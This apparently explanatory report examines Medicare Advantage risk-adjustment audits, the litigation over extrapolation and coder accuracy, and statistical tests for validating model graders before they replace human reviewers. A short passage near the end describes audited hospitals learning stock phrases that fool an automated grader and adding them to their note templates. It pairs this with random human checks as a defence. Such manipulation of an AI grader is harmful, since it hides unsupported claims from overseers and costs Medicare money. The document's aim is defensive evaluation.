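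The calculation overstates the smaller team's work because many contracts have smaller samples, but it also understates it because some hospital records are much longer than a nursing-home chart. Still, it suggests that CMS could audit samples of this size without a model if it hired enough people, though not necessarily every member's records.

CMS missed its deadline. After insurers complained about the burden, it went back to giving them five months to send records, instead of three, and spaced out the start of new audits. In March 2026 it still expected to issue its first findings for 2018 and 2019 later that year. Ferraina's memo lists most parts of the May 2025 plan but doesn't mention the target of 2,000 coders.

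### What the January 2026 memo promises

Ferraina, the acting director of the CMS group that runs the audits, wrote that CMS still planned to buy technology "powered by artificial intelligence" to support its coders and would fully test it before using it in audits. Certified human coders would make "all medical record coding decisions that could result in overpayment determinations".

The last phrase can be read in at least two ways. On a broad reading, a coder must decide every case, because any condition in the sample could turn out to be unsupported. On a narrow reading, the tool could approve the records in which it finds support and send only the rest to a coder. A person would still make every overpayment finding, but nobody would check the tool's approvals, so any it made by mistake would stand.

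The narrow reading would suit insurers, because Medicare would bear the cost of a wrong approval. The memo describes the tool as support for "human coding reviews," which fits the broad reading better.

CMS promised more information about the technology but does not appear to have published any accuracy results by early December 2026. It is also unclear what "fully tested" requires. A tool could match coders on most records, because most diagnoses are supported, and still miss many of the unsupported ones. The commitment to human decisions is in a memo, not a regulation, so CMS could presumably change it, as it changed the period for sending records.

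### The dispute over extrapolation

A coder's decision can cost an insurer much more if CMS may extrapolate from the sample. Suppose coders find an average overpayment of $500 for each of 200 sampled members. CMS could demand $100,000 for those members alone. If the sample represents 20,000 members and CMS extrapolates, the demand becomes $10 million, before any allowance for sampling error. One wrongly rejected diagnosis worth $3,600 would then add $360,000 to the demand.

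CMS's *Medicare and Medicaid Programs; Policy and Technical Changes to the Medicare Advantage* (2023) added extrapolation to the audit rules and allowed any statistically valid method. The rule applied to payments from 2018 onwards. It also rejected the "fee-for-service adjuster", an allowance for errors in traditional Medicare's data, and Humana sued over that decision.

The argument for the adjuster starts from how CMS sets payments. CMS estimates the cost of each condition from traditional Medicare's claims, and some diagnoses on those claims have no support in the medical record either. For example, 100 patients in traditional Medicare might have claims for a disease. If 90 have it and cost an extra $3,000 each, while the other 10 don't have it and cost nothing extra, the average extra cost is $2,700. CMS then pays an insurer $2,700 for each member with the diagnosis.

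An insurer with the same mix of 100 members receives $270,000, which equals the extra cost of its 90 sick members. If auditors then take back $2,700 for each of the ten unsupported diagnoses, the insurer has only $243,000 to cover that cost. Avalere Health's *Overview and Implications of CMS's Proposed Changes to MA RADV* explains that the adjuster would prevent this shortfall by setting a permissible level of error and limiting recovery to errors above it.

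The example assumes that patients with unsupported diagnoses are healthy. If they have the disease but their physicians documented it badly, they raise the average cost as other patients with the disease do, and the case for the adjuster is weaker. CMS argued in 2023 that the legal requirement to match traditional Medicare's expected costs, called actuarial equivalence, does not apply to these audits. The insurers' associations, including Humana's, argue that it does and that audited plans would be systematically underpaid.

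On 25 September 2025 a federal judge in Texas, Reed O'Connor, vacated the rule without deciding which side is right about the costs. According to Crowell & Moring's *Court Vacates CMS's 2023 Final Rule on RADV Audits* (2025), O'Connor found that CMS's reason for dropping the adjuster was not a "logical outgrowth" of the reasoning it had published for comment in 2018, so insurers had no proper chance to respond. Healthcare Dive quotes his warning that insurers could face "enormous unforeseen costs" because the rule applied back to 2018.

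Lawyers and CMS have read the ruling differently. Groom Law Group concluded that CMS had to finish the audits of 2019 payments without extrapolation and with the adjuster. Ferraina wrote that the court had vacated "certain portions" of the rule and that the government would comply while it appealed. In March 2026 CMS said it had designed the audits of 2020 payments to allow extrapolation but had not decided whether to use it.

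The government appealed on 21 November 2025. Economists and health policy scholars supported the government, calling the audits critical for finding unsupported diagnoses, according to Arnall Golden Gregory's *AGG Files Amicus Brief Supporting CMS Medicare Advantage RADV Rule*. The Fifth Circuit scheduled oral argument for 5 October 2026, according to its notice to the parties in *Humana v. Kennedy* (2026), but appears not to have ruled by early December.

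Meanwhile, on 16 November 2026, CMS proposed a broad rule against fraud and waste that includes new changes to these audits. CMS estimates that the changes could bring in about $9 billion for each payment year, and it is taking comments until 19 January 2027 (EconoTimes, *CMS Adds Medicare Advantage Audit Changes to Sweeping Healthcare Proposal*, 2026). The whole rule would save $90 billion over ten years, according to Vaidya's *CMS proposes sweeping reforms to curb healthcare fraud* (2026), so the audits could account for most of the savings. A new rule with a proper comment period might also fix the fault that O'Connor found, whatever the appeals court decides.

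### How accurate are the coders?

CMS says that its coders are certified and that insurers can appeal, but it doesn't appear to publish how often two coders agree on the same record, how many errors its quality checks find or how appeals turn out. Without those figures, it's hard to tell how often the coders are wrong. The overpayment rates of 5% to 8% don't show this, because they measure insurers' errors as judged by the coders, and a careless team could produce the same rate as a strict one.

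Other coders' results are only a rough guide to the reliability of RADV coding. The two Oracle coders who agreed on 44% of office visits had to choose among several levels, while a RADV coder mainly checks whether a record supports a diagnosis. The Ontario abstractors, who had a miss rate of 11% and a false-alarm rate of 9%, had a task closer to RADV coding. Some diagnoses still call for judgement. If a note mentions a cancer that surgeons removed six years ago, the coder has to decide whether the patient was still under treatment for it.

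CMS has removed several disputed diagnoses "associated with coding variation" from its payment formula, according to Georgetown CHIR's *CMS Takes Aim at Upcoding*. The change began to take effect only with 2024 payments, so coders still face disputes over those diagnoses in most of the audit backlog.

### Why a reversal rate is not an error rate

Appeals may seem to offer a ready measure of the coders' accuracy, since each one gives a second verdict on the same diagnosis. But insurers choose which findings to appeal. Suppose coders review 1,000 diagnoses with these results:

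| | Record supports diagnosis | Record doesn't support it | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coder accepts | 855 | 45 | 900 |
| Coder rejects | 20 | 80 | 100 |
| Total | 875 | 125 | 1,000 |

If the insurer appeals the 30 rejections it thinks weakest, including 15 of the 20 mistakes, and the appeal body decides every case correctly, the reversal rate is 50%. If it appeals all 100, the rate is 20%. In both cases, the coders' false-alarm rate is 2.3% (20 of 875) and their miss rate is 36% (45 of 125).

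The reversal rate does not reflect those 45 misses, because an insurer has no reason to appeal a decision that lets it keep money. Coders who became more lenient could therefore have fewer reversals while missing more violations.

New evidence may also lead to a reversal. Medicare's reviewers changed about a third of the denials for which the inspector general had obtained more documents, but many of those denials may have been right given the documents the reviewers first had. An appeal body can also be wrong or apply a different standard from the coders'. A low reversal rate is not good evidence that the coders were accurate if appeals cost so much that insurers contest only the largest findings.

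To estimate the coders' error rates, CMS would have to randomly sample both accepted and rejected diagnoses and have other experts review the same records without seeing the coders' decisions.

### Does a coder who sees the model's answer still decide?

The human-decision rule assumes that the coder adds something to the model's verdict. But people who work with automated advice sometimes accept it without enough checking, which psychologists call automation bias. Coders who see a bill first could be anchored by it in a similar way, but the model's answer comes from a tool that their own employer has approved and presumably expects them to use.

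The effect on an audit could be large. Imagine 1,000 diagnoses, of which 100 are unsupported. The model and the coder each have a false-alarm rate of 5% and a miss rate of 20%, and the coder reviews only the diagnoses that the model has flagged:

| Who decides | Wrong overpayment findings | Unsupported diagnoses passed |
|---|---|---|
| Model alone, or coder alone | 45 | 20 |
| Coder reviews the model's flags independently | 2 | 36 |
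| Coder accepts every flag | 45 | 20 |

An independent coder removes nearly all of the model's false alarms but also increases the number of misses. A coder who always agrees with the model leaves the results unchanged, even though a certified person has signed every finding. Real coders would fall between these two. Even careful coders would remove fewer false alarms than the second row shows, because a badly written record can mislead both the model and the coder.

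In the experiment by Biro and colleagues, physicians missed most of the errors planted in AI-drafted messages. This gives some reason to expect weak checking, but it doesn't prove automation bias, since people also miss a lot without a draft to influence them.

At UC San Diego, reviewers who had already seen the sepsis system's verdicts agreed with it more often than abstractors who had not. However, the team improved the system between the two comparisons, so anchoring may explain all, some or none of the increase.

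Neither study tested coders looking for diagnoses, and the danger for them depends on what the tool reports. If it points to a sentence that documents chronic lung disease, the coder can confirm it in seconds. If it finds no support for the diagnosis, the coder has to read the whole record to confirm that. A hurried coder is therefore most likely to rely on the tool when it finds nothing, which is the result that leads to an overpayment finding. CMS has reserved those decisions for people, and the tool saves the least time on them if the coder checks the record properly.

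CMS could reduce the risk by having coders record their own verdict on such cases before they see the tool's. It could also plant some wrong suggestions and count how often coders follow them. The number of overrides in ordinary work would be harder to interpret, because a low number could mean either that the tool is accurate or that coders are not checking its suggestions.

### Should the decision stay with people?

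The best reason for the rule at present is that the tool has no public record of accuracy. A single model that miscodes one condition would repeat the mistake in every contract it audited. With extrapolation, that mistake could cost one insurer millions of dollars before an appeal exposed it. A coder can also explain a finding that an insurer contests, whereas the workplace study found that model graders often kept a verdict while changing their reason for it. Because the audits use samples, the rule need not be very expensive.

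However, certification does not measure a coder's accuracy. CMS promises to test the tool fully but has published no comparable test of the coders who may overrule it. Hiring 2,000 coders quickly could make matters worse, since an insurer's bill would depend partly on which coders read its records. A model would at least apply one standard to every insurer. Slow human review also delays recoveries, and the programme's last significant recovery was from payments made in 2007. But slow review was not the only cause of that delay, and a faster tool would not have resolved the lawsuit or shortened the months that insurers need to collect records.

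Requiring certified coders to decide is reasonable while nobody outside CMS can check how well the tool works. The case for the rule would weaken if blind tests showed that the model made fewer errors than the coders on the same records. Until then, the rule protects insurers only to the extent that coders actually read the records in which the tool found no support for a diagnosis. It protects Medicare much less, because an unsupported diagnosis that passes both the tool and the coder costs the insurer nothing and gives no one a reason to appeal.

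## Tests a model grader should pass before it replaces a reviewer

CMS has promised to test its coding tool fully, but a tool can pass one kind of test and fail another. Some tests measure whether a model grader agrees with reviewers as closely as reviewers agree with each other, and others measure how often the grader is wrong.

### Comparison with reviewers on the same cases

The simplest test is to have several reviewers and the grader audit the same cases independently. The evaluator then compares agreement between pairs of reviewers with agreement between the grader and each reviewer, using the same statistic for both. The evaluator should also report results separately for cases on which the reviewers were unanimous, because that is where it is hardest to excuse the grader's disagreement on the grounds that people disagree too.

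A grader that does well in a comparison with human reviewers would make judgments similar to theirs, but they could all be wrong. The comparison also has no set pass mark, so the evaluator has to decide how much worse than a person the grader may be.

### The alternative annotator test

Calderon, Reichart and Dror (2025), in *The Alternative Annotator Test for LLM-as-a-Judge*, turned this comparison into a procedure with a yes-or-no result. It requires at least three reviewers, and 50 to 100 cases were usually enough in their experiments. For pass-or-fail verdicts it works as follows:

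1. Set one reviewer aside.
2. On each case, count how many of the other reviewers agree with that reviewer and how many agree with the grader. Whoever has more matches wins the case, and equal counts are a tie.
3. Calculate the share of cases that the grader won or tied, and the share that the reviewer won or tied.
4. Test whether the grader's share is significantly higher than the reviewer's share minus an allowance.
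5. Repeat this for every reviewer, with a correction for running several tests. The grader passes if it beats at least half of them.

The allowance exists because a model is cheaper than a person. Calderon and colleagues suggest 0.2 for experts, 0.15 for trained workers and 0.1 for crowdworkers. With an allowance of 0.2, the grader can pass even if an expert wins outright on nearly 20 percentage points more of the cases than the grader does. Experts get the largest allowance because they are reliable and expensive. This is questionable in an audit, since organisations tend to use experts where mistakes have the worst consequences. Calderon and colleagues do list the consequences of mistakes as a reason to choose a different value.

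Rare violations cause a more serious problem. Suppose three reviewers agree on all 100 claims, passing 94 and failing six. A grader that passes every claim ties with each reviewer on 94 claims and loses on the other six. The grader's share of claims won or tied is 0.94, and each reviewer's is 1. With an allowance of 0.2, the grader counts as beating all three reviewers even though it found no violations.

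The small model Mistral 7B similarly passed the test for consistency in one of the team's datasets, where experts had given news summaries the top score 89% of the time. Mistral also gave mostly top scores, but its scores across the whole dataset barely correlated with the experts' (0.12).

Calderon and colleagues propose weighting each case by how rare its verdict is. The six violations together then count as much as the 94 compliant claims, and the grader's share falls to 0.5, so the grader fails the test. But the weighting also makes the result less precise. By the paper's formula, the 100 weighted claims provide only as much information as about 23 unweighted ones, so an audit with few violations needs a much larger sample.

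Results can also differ between criteria. On images of skin lesions, the models passed the colour criterion but did worse on asymmetry and irregular borders. An evaluator should test a model grader on each line of a rubric separately.

A hospital with only one senior auditor can use a variant that checks whether the grader matches that auditor better than the ordinary reviewers do. Weak reviewers make either version easier to pass, so a published result should include the reviewers' qualifications and how closely they agreed with each other.

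### Swapping a model into a panel

In many audit departments, different people review different cases. *AltRA-Test* (Omar, Dror and colleagues, 2026) presents a test for this situation. A program draws a random sample of cases, picks three human verdicts for each and calculates Krippendorff's alpha. It then replaces one of the three verdicts with the grader's and calculates alpha again. The program repeats this several hundred times, and the grader passes if alpha falls by less than a set margin in at least 95% of the repetitions.

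The default margin is a tenth of the reviewers' disagreement, which is 1 minus alpha. If the reviewers' alpha is 0.60, alpha may fall to 0.56 when the grader replaces one of them. This allows the grader to disagree with reviewers about 15% more often than they disagree with each other, because it belongs to only two of the three pairs on each panel.

Because alpha corrects for chance, this test would catch a grader that passes everything. If three reviewers disagreed as often as the two who audited the 100 claims in the opening example, replacing one of them with that grader would lower alpha from 0.29 to 0.13, and the margin would allow a fall of only 0.07.

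Omar and colleagues tested 18 models on 20 datasets, none from compliance auditing. Models passed in 35.3% of 201 combinations of model and dataset, and in 47.3% when the team counted each model's best prompt. One dataset, of everyday images, had known correct answers. On that dataset, 8 of the 9 combinations of model and prompt at least as accurate as the average person passed, and none of the 36 less accurate ones did.

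The test is unreliable when reviewers barely agree, because the margin grows with their disagreement. In simulations, random verdicts began to pass once alpha fell below 0.1, so Omar and colleagues recommend using the test only when alpha is at least 0.2. The physicians who judged negligence in New York hospitals had a kappa of 0.24, so they would only just qualify. The test also can't detect mistakes that the grader shares with the reviewers.

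### Non-inferiority with a margin fixed in advance

Omar's test is a non-inferiority test, which requires the grader to be not much worse than people. It measures agreement, but an evaluator who has a reference standard can measure errors instead. Before the trial, the evaluator writes down which error rate to compare, how much higher the grader's rate may be than the reviewers' (the margin), and how many cases to use. Reviewers and the grader then audit the same random cases independently, and experts who have seen neither set of verdicts decide the correct verdict for each case. The grader passes if the whole 95% confidence interval for the increase in error rate lies below the margin.

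Finding "no significant difference" would not be enough, because a small study rarely finds one even when the grader is much worse. Before seeing the results, the team has to set a margin for how much worse than the reviewer the grader can be, since it could otherwise choose a margin to fit them. Pakull and colleagues recommend basing thresholds on the decisions that would change if the model replaced the experts. An audit needs separate margins for misses and false alarms, because a grader can reduce either by increasing the other.

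Such trials have to be large. For an 80% chance of passing a grader that is exactly as good as the reviewers, the usual approximation is:

violations needed = 7.85 × share that only one of the two misses / margin²

If the grader and the reviewer each miss 20% of violations, and their mistakes are independent, they will disagree on 32% of violations. A test with a margin of ten percentage points then requires about 250 violations, and a test with a margin of five points requires about 1,000. If 10% of cases are violations, the reviewers would have to audit about 2,500 random cases for the ten-point margin or 10,000 for the five-point margin.

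### Blind adjudication of disagreements

Adjudication costs less than expert review of every case because experts examine only the cases on which the grader and the reviewer disagree. The experts don't know which verdict came from which. If verdicts are pass or fail, exactly one is right in each disagreement. When the grader and the reviewer agree, both are right or both are wrong, so the disagreements alone determine which made fewer mistakes.

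Suppose the grader and the reviewer disagree on 80 of 1,000 cases, and experts side with the grader on 50 of them. The grader was then wrong on 30 of those cases and the reviewer on 50. If both were also wrong on 100 of the cases where they agreed, their totals are 130 and 150 mistakes. The grader makes 20 fewer mistakes however many they share, but only checking the cases where they agreed would show whether it is good enough to use.

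A blinded physician sided with the fact-checking pipeline of Fox and colleagues on all ten disputed notes. Ten coin flips would all land the same way only 0.2% of the time (2 × 0.5¹⁰). Blinding was particularly important because the physician was also an author of the paper. In an audit, the evaluator would have to remove the written justifications or put them in a common format, since a model's style could reveal which judgment was the model's.

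### Correcting an audit's error rate

A grader that is not good enough to judge single cases can still help to estimate a total, if the auditor corrects for its mistakes. Suppose 10% of diagnoses are unsupported, and the grader catches 90% of them and wrongly flags 5% of the rest. For every 1,000 diagnoses, the results are:

| | Grader flags | Grader passes | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unsupported | 90 | 10 | 100 |
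| Supported | 45 | 855 | 900 |
| Total | 135 | 865 | 1,000 |

The grader reports an error rate of 13.5%. Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, recommend a correction that Rogan and Gladen published in 1978 for medical screening tests:

true rate = (observed rate + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

Sensitivity is 1 minus the miss rate, here 0.90, and specificity is 1 minus the false-alarm rate, here 0.95. The formula gives (0.135 + 0.95 − 1) / (0.90 + 0.95 − 1) = 0.085 / 0.85 = 10%. On $100 million of payments of equal size, the auditor would have reported $13.5 million in overpayments instead of $10 million.

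The formula corrects the total but not the individual verdicts. The grader still wrongly flagged 45 of the 135 diagnoses and missed ten that it should have flagged, and the formula can't identify which diagnoses these are. If the auditor cut every demand by 26% to reach the right total, providers with sound records would still repay money they don't owe, and providers with unsupported diagnoses would repay too little.

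The uncorrected rate is too high whenever false alarms outnumber misses, which for this grader happens at any true rate below one third. If 2% of diagnoses were unsupported, the uncorrected rate would be 6.7%, more than three times the true rate.

In practice, the auditor has to estimate sensitivity and specificity from cases that reviewers have also checked, which adds uncertainty. Suppose the grader reads 100,000 diagnoses, and reviewers check a random 500 of them and find 50 unsupported. If the grader performs on those 500 as it does overall, the 95% confidence interval for the corrected rate is about 7.6% to 12.4%, or $7.6 million to $12.4 million. Most of that width comes from uncertainty in the false-alarm rate, which applies to the 90% of diagnoses that are supported.

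*Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) shows that the correction is unstable when the grader is weak. The formula divides by sensitivity + specificity − 1, so any error in the numerator grows as that divisor shrinks. The divisor is 0.85 in the example but only about 0.22 for Fox's pipeline on the constructed notes, and dividing by 0.22 would multiply such errors by more than four.

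The correction also assumes that the grader's sensitivity and specificity are the same wherever the auditor applies the correction. Fiedler tested this by having a model grade two other models' answers to biology questions. Sensitivity + specificity − 1 was 0.38 for one model's answers and 0.09 for the other's. Applying the same correction to both sets of answers made the more accurate model appear less accurate.

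The same could happen to hospitals. Suppose the grader wrongly flags 8% of supported diagnoses at a hospital with an unusual style of notes, but the auditor corrects for only 5%. If the hospital's true rate is 10%, its corrected rate would be 13.2%. The false-alarm rate of Fox's single prompt also varied widely between scribes, so auditors should check the rates for each major source of records.

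### Prediction-powered inference

An alternative method avoids estimating sensitivity and specificity. Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2023) introduced it in *Prediction-Powered Inference*, and it makes no assumptions about how the model works. For an audit, the estimate is:

true rate = grader's rate on all cases − (grader's rate − reviewers' rate) on the checked cases

If the grader flags 13.5% of the checked diagnoses and the reviewers fail 10% of them, the auditor subtracts 3.5 percentage points from the grader's overall rate. The same subtraction works for average overpayments in dollars, which is useful because real payments differ in size.

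Chen, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation*, proved that this method is more precise than the Rogan–Gladen correction in large samples. A tuned version, which Angelopoulos (2023) described in *PPI++*, gives the grader's verdicts less weight when they are less informative. Applying the formulas of Chen and colleagues to the same 100,000 diagnoses and 500 human checks gives these intervals:

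| Method | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|
| Grader's uncorrected rate | 13.3% to 13.7% |
| Reviewers' 500 checks alone | 7.4% to 12.6% |
| Rogan–Gladen correction | 7.6% to 12.4% |
| Prediction-powered inference | 8.0% to 12.0% |
| Tuned version | 8.2% to 11.8% |

The uncorrected rate is the only estimate whose interval excludes the true 10%, even though it looks the most precise. The Rogan–Gladen correction is barely better than using the 500 human checks alone. Even the tuned version narrows the interval by only about a third, so an auditor who needs only a total should first consider whether a modest human sample would be enough.

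Prediction-powered inference needs a random sample of the cases under audit. Auditors often add violations to a test set to measure the miss rate, which makes the method's correction wrong. If half of the checked diagnoses were unsupported, the method would estimate 16% instead of 10%. The Rogan–Gladen correction would still give 10%. Lee and colleagues point out that it depends only on the grader's error rate for each kind of case.

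With very few human checks, prediction-powered inference can do worse than using the checks alone. *evalstats*, the software described in *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results* (2026), requires at least 15. That minimum is too low for most audits, because if 6% of cases are violations, a random sample of 15 would contain none 40% of the time.

Sometimes the auditor only needs to know whether an organisation's error rate is above a legal or contractual limit. *Noisy but Valid* (2026) describes a test that could serve this purpose. It estimates the grader's error rates from human-labelled cases and allows for them when testing the larger unlabelled set.

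### Finding enough rare violations

The number of violations in a test limits what it can show about a grader's miss rate, however many compliant cases it includes. If a grader catches all of 59 randomly chosen violations, the evaluator can be 95% confident that its miss rate is below 5%. If 2% of cases contain violations, finding 59 would take a random sample of about 3,000 cases.

Checking everything the grader flagged and a sample of what it passed is more efficient, but it leaves the miss rate very uncertain. Suppose the grader in the example audits 10,000 diagnoses. Reviewers check all 1,350 flags and confirm 900. They also check 500 of the 8,650 passes and find six unsupported diagnoses. Scaled up to all the passes, that is about 104 misses, or a miss rate of about 10%. But the 95% confidence interval for six in 500 runs from about 0.4% to 2.6%, so the miss rate could be anywhere from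 4% to 20%, even after 1,850 reviews.

An evaluator can plant as many known violations as the test needs, but the result depends on whether they resemble real ones. A grader could catch obvious planted violations and still miss subtle ones in a real audit.

### What published validations leave out

Li and colleagues, who proposed the MedJUDGE framework, found in their review that most published studies fall far short of these standards. Among the 36 health-care studies with any human involvement, the median number of human evaluators was three, and only five studies had 20 or more. Three studies tested for position bias, two for self-preference and one for a preference for length. Only one examined whether results differed by race, gender or socioeconomic status.

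None of the 49 studies tested whether a grader's verdicts stayed stable over time or whether its severity judgements were well calibrated. Only one grader had reached production use, and four had reached the prototype stage. OpenAI's GPT models were graders in 36 studies and the only graders in 27, so there is little evidence on how results vary between suppliers.

MedJUDGE groups its requirements under validity, safety and accountability, and varies them across three levels of clinical risk. It is a proposal based on gaps in the literature, and meeting its requirements would not by itself establish a grader's error rate.

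### Retesting after a change

A new model version, a reworded prompt or a revised audit rule can each change a grader's error rates. Fiedler cites industry guidance that recommends rerunning an evaluation on the same human-labelled cases whenever the model changes. This takes little expert time, because experts only have to examine the cases on which the old and new versions disagree.

A fixed set of test cases becomes less useful over time. If developers keep adjusting a prompt to suit it, the prompt will eventually fit the peculiarities of those cases, and a change in the rules can make some of the set's answers wrong. An auditor should therefore also have reviewers regularly check new random cases.

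Monitoring the share of cases that the grader flags is not a substitute for testing its accuracy, because that share can stay the same while accuracy falls. Suppose 10% of diagnoses are unsupported, and an update halves the share of these that the grader catches, from 90% to 45%, and doubles its false-alarm rate, from 5% to 10%. The grader would flag 13.5% of cases both before and after the update. Correcting that figure with the old error rates would still give 10%, but two thirds of the flags would now be wrong, up from one third.

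### When audited parties learn what the grader accepts

Providers and companies have a reason to learn what satisfies an automated auditor, and Li and colleagues list adversarial manipulation among the known risks of model graders. A hospital might discover that the auditor accepts a diagnosis when the note includes a stock phrase about the patient's treatment, and add that phrase to its note templates. People can learn a human auditor's habits too, but one model may audit every hospital in a programme, so a phrase that works at one hospital could work at all of them.

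If such phrases reduced the share of unsupported diagnoses that the grader catches from 90% to 60%, the grader would flag 10.5% of diagnoses, and correcting that figure with the old rates would give 6.5%. On $100 million of payments, the auditor would underestimate overpayments by about $3.5 million and might conclude that documentation had improved.

Having human reviewers check randomly chosen passes would reveal the change, as long as nobody could predict which cases they would read. Keeping the prompt secret might slow adaptation, but audited parties still need to know the rules, so an auditor could publish the rubric and withhold the exact wording and examples given to the model.

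### Evidence for triage, second reading and sole decision

How much evidence a grader needs depends on what happens after its verdict:

| Use | What people still do | Main evidence needed |
|---|---|---|
| Triage | Decide only the cases that the grader flags | A low miss rate, with continuing random checks of passed cases |
| Second reading | Audit every case before seeing the grader's verdict, then resolve disagreements | Proof that the grader catches violations that reviewers miss, at an acceptable cost in extra reviews |
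| Sole decision | Hear appeals and check random samples | Non-inferiority on misses and false alarms, in each important group of cases, and reasons stable enough to contest |

Triage is less safe than it may seem, because a person confirms every failure but the grader's passes are final. In the running example, reviewers would read 135 diagnoses instead of 1,000, and the ten misses would go uncorrected. False alarms mostly just take up reviewers' time, as long as reviewers judge each flag for themselves.

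Even a mediocre grader can be useful as a second reader. Suppose a reviewer is as accurate as the coder in the Medicare example, with 20 misses and 45 false alarms on 1,000 diagnoses. If the grader's mistakes were independent of the reviewer's, the two would disagree on about 112 diagnoses. An adjudicator who resolved all of those correctly would leave only about two misses and two false alarms. Real mistakes overlap, so the evaluator has to measure how often the grader and the reviewer miss the same violations. The trial should also use the actual workflow.

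Letting a grader decide alone requires the strongest evidence, and CMS's human-decision rule currently prohibits it for overpayment findings. A third of the example grader's flags are wrong. For 95% of its flags to be right at the same violation rate and sensitivity, its false-alarm rate would have to fall from 5% to about 0.5%. Showing a rate that low with 95% confidence would require testing the grader on about 570 supported diagnoses with no false alarms, or about 900 with one.
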